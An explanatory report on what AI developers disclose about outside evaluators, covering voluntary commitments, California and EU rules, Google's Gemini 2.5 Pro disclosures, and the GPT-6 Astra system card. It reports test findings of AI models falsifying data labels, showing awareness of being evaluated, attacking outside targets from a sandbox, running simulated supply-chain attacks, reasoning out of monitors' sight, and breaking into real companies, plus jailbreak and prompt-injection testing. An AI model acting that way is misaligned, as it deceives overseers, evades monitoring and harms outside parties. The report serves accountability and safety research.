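# What AI companies disclose about the outsiders who test and advise on model safety

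## What does it mean that outsiders tested or advised on an AI model?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, run safety evaluations before releasing them. A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Many companies also bring in outside evaluators or advisers. Outside evaluators are people or organisations that do not work for the developer and test the model or review the developer's tests. Advisers give the company opinions or guidance and need not test anything or publish a finding.

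People want outsiders involved because a developer has a stake in how its own model does on safety tests. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told a university workshop in October 2024 that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

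Most readers learn about this work from a sentence or two in something a company has published, and some of those sentences are much more informative than others. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about outside testing before release. In its answer, which appears in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI mentioned "the US and UK AI Safety Institutes" and independent labs "such as METR, Apollo Research, and Pattern Labs". It added that outside assessors had received early versions of the o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. This answer is fairly detailed, though "such as" means the list of labs may be incomplete.

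The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases its claim that the model resists jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse) partly on a "program of rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". The overview doesn't name any of the testers, so "external" could refer to a specialist firm contracted for a month or a few freelancers working for a weekend.

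Two documents from the developers' side classify the work such phrases describe. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides its outside assessments into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, sorts assessments by purpose, which may be to confirm the developer's own results, test its safety claims by different methods (the Forum calls this robustness), or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum says outside assessments complement a company's internal safety process rather than replace it. In practice, this means that in almost every role below, the company makes the decisions after outsiders report their findings.

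### Testing the model, or checking the tests

Open-ended testing, in which an outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions about the model, best fits the phrase "independent evaluation." METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model covertly works against its developers' intentions.

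OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. To support such tests, it gives evaluators early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training that may differ from the one the public gets. Groups that tested biology and hacking had the model both with and without its safety mitigations. Several others could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI gives a good reason for this extra access: signs that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test may appear only in the chain of thought.

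This testing produces a score or a report, which OpenAI uses to supplement the tests it runs under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that outside teams' methods vary in quality and that few people know both the subject and how to draw out a model's full ability. But when several teams reach similar conclusions by different methods, their combined results are better evidence than any one team's.

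An outsider can also rerun the developer's own tests. The Forum calls this replication and says assessors mostly do it for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which developers often find hard to supply in full. Replication can reveal coding errors or show that a result depends on a prompt's exact wording, but it can't show whether the test was sensible in the first place.

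A methodology reviewer reads the test designs, scoring rules and statistics to judge whether a test measures what the company claims, and may never run the model. A quiz on pathogens, for example, might measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

OpenAI used reviewers of this kind for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI worried that a malicious user could train the models further to make them dangerous, so it did that training itself to estimate the worst case. Few organisations outside the big laboratories could have repeated the experiment. Over several weeks, the reviewers read records of the test runs and details of the method, then sent recommendations. OpenAI chose which to adopt and changed the final procedure accordingly.

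This seems a reasonable use of outsiders' time, but "external experts reviewed our approach" does not necessarily mean that an outsider ran any tests. The Forum acknowledges that methodology review cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. The same limit applies to what the Forum calls a holistic review, where the outsider follows the company's whole argument from its evidence to its conclusion that a model is safe enough. Such a reviewer can spot a circular argument or a missing premise, but the documents describe the safeguards as the company designed them, and the safeguards may work differently in practice.

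Subject experts also test the model directly, but in a less structured way. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel to work through biological scenarios of their own, from start to finish, on a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer any request, however harmful. The experts then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice, and noted where it gave real step-by-step help and where it gave only a summary. OpenAI collected their answers through surveys and used them as one input to its own assessment. This method draws on practical knowledge that a fixed quiz lacks, but its results for novices are expert guesses, because nobody in the exercise observed a novice.

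### Red teamers, governments, councils and auditors

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, in order to find weaknesses. OpenAI distinguishes it from expert probing, in which experts judge how useful the model's help would be, while red teamers stress-test particular safeguards. The two jobs often require opposite kinds of access, because people measuring a dangerous ability want the safeguards off, while red teamers usually want them on, much as a real attacker would find them. A list of known weaknesses also helps red teamers avoid rediscovering them.

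This kind of testing produces either a set of attacks that worked, which the company can then try to block, or a success rate. Further down the Astra card, for instance, OpenAI does name an outsider, Gray Swan, a firm that builds automated attack tools. Its test covered indirect prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A low rate is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks in the set, and the Forum warns that the worst attacks may be discovered only after release.

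Government institutes do several of these jobs at once. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. OpenAI used their earlier names in its survey answer.

A government institute can publish findings that the company would not have chosen to emphasize. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported that the model had created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. UK AISI ran those tests on a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and the tests touched no real system. OpenAI had released Astra on September 3, almost four weeks before Constantin's account appeared. UK AISI describes an evaluation as a "snapshot" of a system's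 capabilities and vulnerabilities, which is an appropriately modest claim.

Advisory councils have less direct contact with the model. OpenAI lists a Global Physician Network and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which help guide its work on mental health. Members may see a draft policy, sample answers or a presentation. They give advice, which the company can accept or reject, and it can truthfully say it consulted experts either way.

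"Auditor" is the least clearly defined of the titles. In finance, an auditor checks a company's accounts against an established standard and signs an opinion. An AI auditor would look less at the model than at the company's records and procedures, and at whether the company followed its own policy. Where the evidence has to stay confidential, the result might be an attestation, a formal statement by a named party that a fact is true. But the Forum reported in 2025 that technical standards for frontier capability evaluations were lacking, so an AI auditor has less to check against than a financial one. Auditing and evaluating are rather different jobs, but a White House document signed by executives of six technology companies in September 2026 includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

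The newest role is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works for a period inside a company with access to some internal systems and staff. OpenAI announced its first four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data and talks with engineers, depending on what each group needs. The groups' findings are intended for different audiences. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises insights for both the company and the public, while the "primary audience" for another group, Goodfire, is OpenAI's own researchers.

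### Where the statements appear

The main source is the system card, the report a company publishes with a model on its testing, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card. These reports are long, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on training data, internal use, biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards. Outsiders can appear in any of these parts, so the overview is a poor guide to who took part. In the Astra card, OpenAI gave UK AISI and Apollo Research sections under their own names, but far into the document. Cards also change. OpenAI amended the Astra card on at least three days in the month after release, once to correct health scores distorted by a faulty test set-up, so it helps to note the date of the version quoted.

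A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached. A company can promise outside testing in its framework, but that promise is not evidence that the testing took place. A risk report presents the company's overall case about the danger its models pose, and may include an outside reviewer's opinion of that case. Companies also announce partnerships in blog posts, often before the work has begun.

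The evaluator's own website is easy to overlook but often the best place to find details of an evaluation. Some evaluators publish their full reports there, as NPR found, while a system card may include little detail about how the evaluators reached their results. METR published its own report on GPT-5, and Apollo Research published its own on OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI reviewed both reports before they were published.

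### Five things a disclosure can cover

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators. They asked for openness about methods and findings, the nature of the access and the broader terms of the work. Their request was about embedded evaluators, but the list suits any outside work. Adding the outsider's identity and the company's response gives five things to look for: who did the work, what access they had, what method they used, on what terms they worked, and what they found and what the company did about it.

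When a company names an outsider, readers can check the outsider's record and look for ties to the company, but people still dispute whether such outsiders are independent. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR, however, that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies at some point.

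Access covers which checkpoint the outsider had, whether the safeguards were on, whether the chain of thought was visible, and how long the access lasted. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with Astra before release but that it got four. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more business days.

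The method includes both the test and the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and computing power that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. If testers put little effort into elicitation, a weak result is poor evidence of what the model can do. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry (ISED) sets the sensible standard that readers should be able to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation, and other evaluators should be able to repeat it where feasible.

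The terms of an evaluator's work are the pay, the confidentiality rules and any review right, which is a contractual right for the company to read, redact or block the evaluator's text before publication. Evaluators care about being able to disclose these terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that an essential part of the arrangement is OpenAI's agreement that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

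Most people look for the outsiders' findings, and companies often disclose them. The company's response to those findings is easier to leave out. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had not adopted the others. The Gray Swan passage in the Astra card gives the attack rates but doesn't describe any changes OpenAI made because of them.

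## What have companies promised to disclose, and what does the law now require?

Companies made promises before the laws were passed. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House that included outside testing, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023).

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies committed to internal and external red teaming for all major releases within scope, "drawing on independent domain experts". They agreed to pay particular attention to weapons, hacking, self-replication and societal harms such as bias. They also committed to disclosing their red-teaming procedures and publishing a report on each significant new model. The report should cover safety evaluations, significant limitations and the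 results of adversarial testing, but companies could withhold details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

None of this required a company to name the experts, describe their contracts or let them publish. The commitments also set no deadline for the report, a gap that became important in 2025. They covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, which in July 2023 meant more powerful than GPT-4 or Claude 2.

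That limit makes sense in a pledge about the most dangerous models, but each company decides whether a model qualifies. OpenAI made a similar distinction in 2025, when it announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks.

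### What the Seoul commitments added

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul that the UK and South Korea co-hosted. The UK government announced the list, which included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). TIME and Nolan both mistakenly date the summit to February 2024.

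The eighth commitment in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA's archived copy, 2024) matters most here. In it, companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks, and whether they follow those frameworks. The examples of external actors are governments, civil society, academics and the public.

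To keep this promise, a company that used no outsiders would have to say so. It is less clear whether a company that did use outsiders has to name them. The examples are types of organisation, so a company could argue that "academics tested the model" is enough to identify them. But the word "how" surely requires some account of what the outsiders did, beyond the fact that they took part.

Under the seventh commitment, which concerns openness about risk assessments and safeguards, companies may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home government. The eighth commitment has no such exemption, so commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for refusing to say whether a government institute tested a model.

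The signatories were more cautious about promising the tests themselves. They affirmed external red teaming for "severe and novel threats" as a current best practice, but said only that their risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". A company can therefore decide that outside evaluation isn't appropriate for a particular model, as long as it says that no outsiders took part.

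OpenAI reported on its progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The company named METR and Apollo Research as partners and said that the US and UK institutes had run capability evaluations on its o1-preview and o1 models. The update covers who took part reasonably well. It doesn't include what those partners found or the terms they worked on, but the Seoul commitments don't clearly require either.

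### Gemini 2.5 Pro as a test of the promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. The model was free for anyone to use, and Google published no safety testing information alongside it, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Google had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments.

Google explained that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said on April 3 that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, its name for a system card, at the full launch. Google wanted to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it first. But the release is hard to describe as limited, because days earlier, as TIME pointed out, Google had made the model available to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds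 of millions.

Fortune asked Google whether the UK or US government institute had evaluated the model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on April 9, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the company didn't answer that question. It said only that it had run tests before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming". Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute, so a yes or no would have been informative.

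Google published the first model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), on April 16, 22 days after releasing the model. It has a cover and seven numbered pages, and much of it is about benchmark performance. It doesn't mention any outside organisation that tested the model's safety.

In the card, Google described "assurance evaluations" by evaluators "who sit outside of the model development team", a phrase that could mislead someone skimming for outside testers. These evaluators appear to be Google staff from another part of the company, since the same section credits Google's "internal safety, security, and responsibility teams". Separating testers from developers is sensible, but it isn't outside evaluation in the sense of the Seoul commitments.

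Google also gave few safety results. For example, it reported that the rate of policy violations in an automated text test had fallen by 3.6% compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro. It listed evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, but didn't give their results and said that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

On April 28 Google added a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations, in which it concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google now mentioned "third-party external testers", but didn't name them or say whether UK AISI was among them. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), an update dated May 9, extended the card to cover the March experimental version by name. PauseAI found that none of the technical reports Google published up to June named the testers either.

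Sixty UK parliamentarians from several parties then signed an open letter, which PauseAI's British branch released on August 29. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timeline, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each model, with the dates of their tests.

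Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. A spokesperson said its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with outside experts such as Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Those names emerged five months after the release, in a statement to the magazine. Google added that UK AISI had received the model only after March 25. The institute's work may still have been valuable, but it can't have influenced the decision to release the model in March.

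The case that Google broke its promises on timing is weaker than its critics suggest, because neither set of commitments includes a deadline for publishing a report after a release. Fortune quoted Google in April as calling any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate", and PauseAI itself accuses the company of violating only "the spirit" of the commitment on risk assessment. Still, a report published weeks after millions of people have started using a model is much less useful than one published on the day of release.

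The complaint about outside testers is much stronger. Google had promised to explain how outsiders took part, but for five months its critics could find only a phrase in its documents acknowledging that there were outside testers. Google also declined to answer a journalist's direct question on the subject. This seems to breach the eighth commitment on any natural reading, even if the commitment doesn't require names.

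Like Google, other companies fell short of their promises. OpenAI said in its February 2025 update that it would publish a system card for Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, before it expanded access. TIME reported that the card came 22 days after the launch. TIME also reported in August that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. The promises were voluntary, so nobody could fine the companies for breaking them.

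### What the companies' own frameworks promise

The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which could have made the promise about outsiders more precise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published. The team, based mainly at the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

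Scores for the transparency of evaluation results ranged more widely, from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it committed to sharing summaries with the public, its board and government bodies. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%. Google DeepMind, the part of Google that develops Gemini, scored 43% for "aiming" to inform governments about dangerous models, but it did not commit to publishing evaluation results.

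The researchers also checked whether companies had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all 12 scored 0%. Even Anthropic's 77% for transparency therefore reflects promises about what Anthropic itself will share, with no promise to let outsiders report their findings without interference.

A score of zero means that a company didn't mention such a commitment. It isn't evidence that the company has ever suppressed a report, and a company could grant this freedom in a contract without putting it in its framework. The researchers acknowledge that some of the other scores depend on judgement, such as whether a passage is worth 25% or 50%. But the zeros are probably the most reliable numbers in the study, because checking that a promise is absent is much easier than grading a vague one.

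Most promises to use outsiders left the decision to the company. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% for having third parties repeat their capability evaluations. Stelling and colleagues describe this kind of outside involvement as discretionary. Commitments to external audits were somewhat firmer. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promised annual external audits of its compliance and scored 90%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. Anthropic promised a third-party review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures.

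Companies can also rewrite these documents. xAI's draft framework from February 2025 committed the company to having external red teams test its safeguards. By August, xAI had replaced this with a statement that it "may" give outside red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues note that changes like this could reflect learning, or a change in what the company says rather than what it does. As they point out, outsiders can't tell which without a published explanation. The researchers scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

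### California and New York: a summary for the public

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards.

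By the time such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. This requirement makes part of the Seoul promise a legal duty and sets a deadline, which the voluntary commitments did not.

But a summary of the extent of outside involvement can be very short. A company could probably comply by writing that two external organisations had tested the model for biological and cyber risks, because the law doesn't explicitly require names, test methods or contract terms. It also doesn't require companies to use outside evaluators. Companies may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

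The state receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their own models, along with reports of serious safety incidents. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. This may be the law's most useful rule for readers of system cards, since a company that falsely claimed an outside test had taken place would risk a penalty as well as its reputation.

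The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. Stelling and colleagues warn that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under the California law, shows why this uncertainty matters. In it, the company writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" when it assesses risks or safeguards, and that this input "may include independent third-party evaluators". OpenAI has to follow its framework, but it could consult nobody and still comply with this part. Although the company does arrange a great deal of outside testing, the wording gives the attorney general very little to enforce.

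New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, so it also relies mainly on published frameworks and reports. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### The European Union: more detail, mostly for the regulator

The EU's AI Act goes further on outside evaluation, but most of the resulting information goes to officials. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. These duties have applied since August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

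Companies can demonstrate compliance with the Act by signing a Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. Under the Code, a signatory must test its model and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. A company can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for suitable evaluators and failed to find any.

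The company then sends a detailed report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company explains how it chose the outside evaluators and what access and resources they had, and includes their reports if available. If it used no outside evaluators, it has to explain which exception applied.

However, the company has to include evaluators' reports only as far as confidentiality obligations allow, so a strict confidentiality agreement could limit what the regulator sees. The public receives even less, because signatories publish only summaries of their framework and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove commercially sensitive information first.

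OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the public summary of its European safety framework. This makes the phrase "may solicit" rather odd, because the Code treats outside evaluation as the normal case, with exceptions. The wording doesn't prove a breach, since the full framework goes to the AI Office and could contain a firmer commitment. But someone who read only the summary would think outside evaluation was optional.

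So a European regulator may know which outsiders tested a model and under what conditions, while a reader in California knows only roughly how much outside testing took place. There are decent reasons to keep some information from the public, such as test details that would help someone build a weapon, but those reasons don't obviously apply to an evaluator's name or how many days it had access to the model.

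### The federal position in the United States

The federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised a framework for these reviews by early August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say whether a company took part.

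OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose in September that the company had submitted Astra for review, telling Axios that the process had been "productive". But the framework is confidential, so readers cannot find out what the government looked for or what standard the model had to meet. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House to ask it to release the framework. The White House did not respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News.

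The secrecy of the federal process doesn't release companies from their earlier promises. The Seoul commitments name governments as an example of an external actor, so a signatory that submits a model for federal review has already agreed to explain the government's role. It could do this without revealing the government's methods.

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, which includes the pledge NPR reported about an outside auditor or evaluator, is also voluntary. A company that ignored it might be embarrassed but would face no legal penalty. Like the 2023 commitments, it will probably be most useful as something journalists and legislators can quote back at the companies that signed it.

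A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would write outside checking into law by creating licensed "Independent Verification Organizations", made up of technical experts from outside AI companies. These organizations would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill by comparing AI with aircraft, medicines and company accounts, where the maker doesn't have the final say on its own product. They also expect a trusted outside verdict to help insurers price AI risks. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model of oversight, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University.

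Freedman and Hadfield's main evidence is the incidents that companies disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield say the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them.

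This argument is convincing for Anthropic, since nobody had detected the break-ins at the time. It is less convincing for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity and could have spoken up. It's also not clear that a licensed verifier would have caught either problem, since an organisation that reviews a company's safety framework won't necessarily notice that a contractor has accidentally connected a test to the internet. The stronger argument for the bill is that outsiders can't currently tell a company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one.

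California legislators proposed related bills in 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm those models caused. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits. Readers would learn little from either approach unless the certifiers and auditors also published their findings, and who pays them is another problem.

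The table compares the commitments and rules whose disclosure terms are specific enough to set side by side.

| Text | Who tested | Method | Terms | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 (voluntary) | Independent experts take part, but companies need not name them | Companies publish their red-teaming procedures | No requirement | Companies publish evaluations and adversarial test results, except where publication would be irresponsible |
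| Seoul commitments, 2024 (voluntary) | Companies explain how, if at all, outsiders take part | Some account of the outsiders' role | No requirement | Companies are open about risk assessment, with exemptions for risk and commercial secrets |
| California SB 53, in force January 2026 | Public summary of the extent of third-party involvement | Public summary of risk assessments | No specific requirement | Public summary of results, with redactions |
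| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Regulator learns how the company chose its evaluators, or why it used none | Regulator learns what access and resources evaluators had | No general duty to publish them | Regulator receives available reports, subject to confidentiality; the public gets a summary where necessary |
| Federal testing framework, 2026 (voluntary) | No duty to say whether a company took part | Unpublished as of September 2026 | Unpublished as of September 2026 | No duty to release results |

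## How much do companies say about who tested their models?

California's law doesn't require companies to tell the public who tested a model, and under Europe's code, companies give those details mainly to the regulator. Companies therefore name testers in their system cards largely by choice. OpenAI named the specialist organisations that measured GPT-6 Astra's abilities and behaviour, but not the contractors who tried to break the safeguards or the individual experts the company consulted. Anthropic also names some of its testers, while Google has been more reluctant.

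Companies used to disclose less. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi places OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 in an earlier phase, when companies relied on vivid examples of risk and accounts of how they had reduced it. Samadi finds that the documents for Anthropic's Claude 4 and Meta's Muse Spark are much more explicit about outside evaluations.

Accounts of external testing could still be very short. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), external evaluations took up two of the Claude 4 card's 122 pages, compared with 36 for Anthropic's evaluations of severe risks and 29 for its assessment of the model's alignment. Page counts are a crude measure, since a paragraph with a tester's name, access and result can be more informative than ten pages of charts, but two pages leave little room to describe methods.

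### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI named five outside testers in the Astra card: UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Gray Swan and Irregular, a security company that evaluates models' hacking abilities. The table shows what OpenAI disclosed about each, and about four red-teaming organisations it did not name.

| Tester | Risk tested | Access and time | Whose words | Changes OpenAI credits to the findings |
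|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Attacks outside the assigned task, sabotage of safety research, ability to evade monitoring | Could read the raw chain of thought; "limited" time, with no number of days | Third-person summary, with the institute's caveats | None |
| Apollo Research | Strategic deception and sabotage | Near-final version for three days, two of them with fast access and a visible chain of thought | Third-person summary, with Apollo's caveats | None |
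| SecureBio | Biological abilities and safeguards | Pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints, plus two versions with safeguards; no number of days | Third-person summary | None |
| Irregular | Offensive hacking | Sandboxes without public internet access; no number of days | Third-person summary | None |
| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions in files and web pages | Checkpoint with safeguards on; no number of days | Third-person summary | None |
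| Four unnamed organisations | Jailbreaks | A testing interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request; no number of days | OpenAI's summary | None; they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

OpenAI gives testing time in days only for Apollo. SecureBio had four days, which readers know only because SecureBio disclosed it. The "limited amount of testing time" described for UK AISI could mean two days or two weeks.

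Apollo's section shows why testing time matters. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the model's highest reasoning setting, Apollo also found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. A model might behave better when it knows it is being tested. Apollo said that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour don't provide substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

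OpenAI deserves credit for printing that warning. However, in the card's overview it says flatly that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", based on its own evaluations. Someone who read only the overview wouldn't learn that an outside specialist had declined to draw a conclusion from the tests it had run.

UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples (about 12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A press account of the institute's tests later that month gave a figure of 29.2%. The 12% and 29.2% figures may come from different test conditions, but the card doesn't include the higher one.

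The institute also measured how well Astra solves mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, because monitors can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. It estimated that Astra could do problems about 31 minutes long this way, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cites this result in its discussion of why Astra is harder to monitor. UK AISI said it hadn't tested whether Astra evades monitors and couldn't complete its tests of the model working as an agent.

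OpenAI wrote up all of these findings in the third person ("Apollo believes", "UK AISI found"). It doesn't say in those sections whether the testers drafted or approved the text. The surviving caveats suggest that the testers had some influence over it, but readers can't tell how much.

A company's own testers sometimes reach a harsher verdict than outsiders do. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In tests by OpenAI's own experts, Astra broke into a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours and developed a working attack on the official release of a browser after 41 hours in total. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking, which its framework defines largely by success against hardened targets.

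The difference may come from elicitation. OpenAI let Astra run for many hours with up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task), but doesn't say how much computing power Irregular's tests used. Irregular's results alone would have been weaker evidence for the Critical rating. Because OpenAI published both sets of results and named the outside firm, readers can see the disagreement and ask Irregular about it.

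### The testers without names

Readers can't do this with the four private organisations that tried to jailbreak Astra. Their work is a large part of the "external" jailbreak testing that OpenAI cites in the card's overview. OpenAI does say that the testers combined human experts with automated methods, had worked with the company across several launches, and could see which safeguard layer had stopped each attempt.

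The four organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to get the model to do things that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked whether the attack had made the model worse at the task. The organisations could therefore have found smaller weaknesses that didn't qualify. OpenAI's internal red teamers, who could also read the model's chain of thought and the company's internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place for these.

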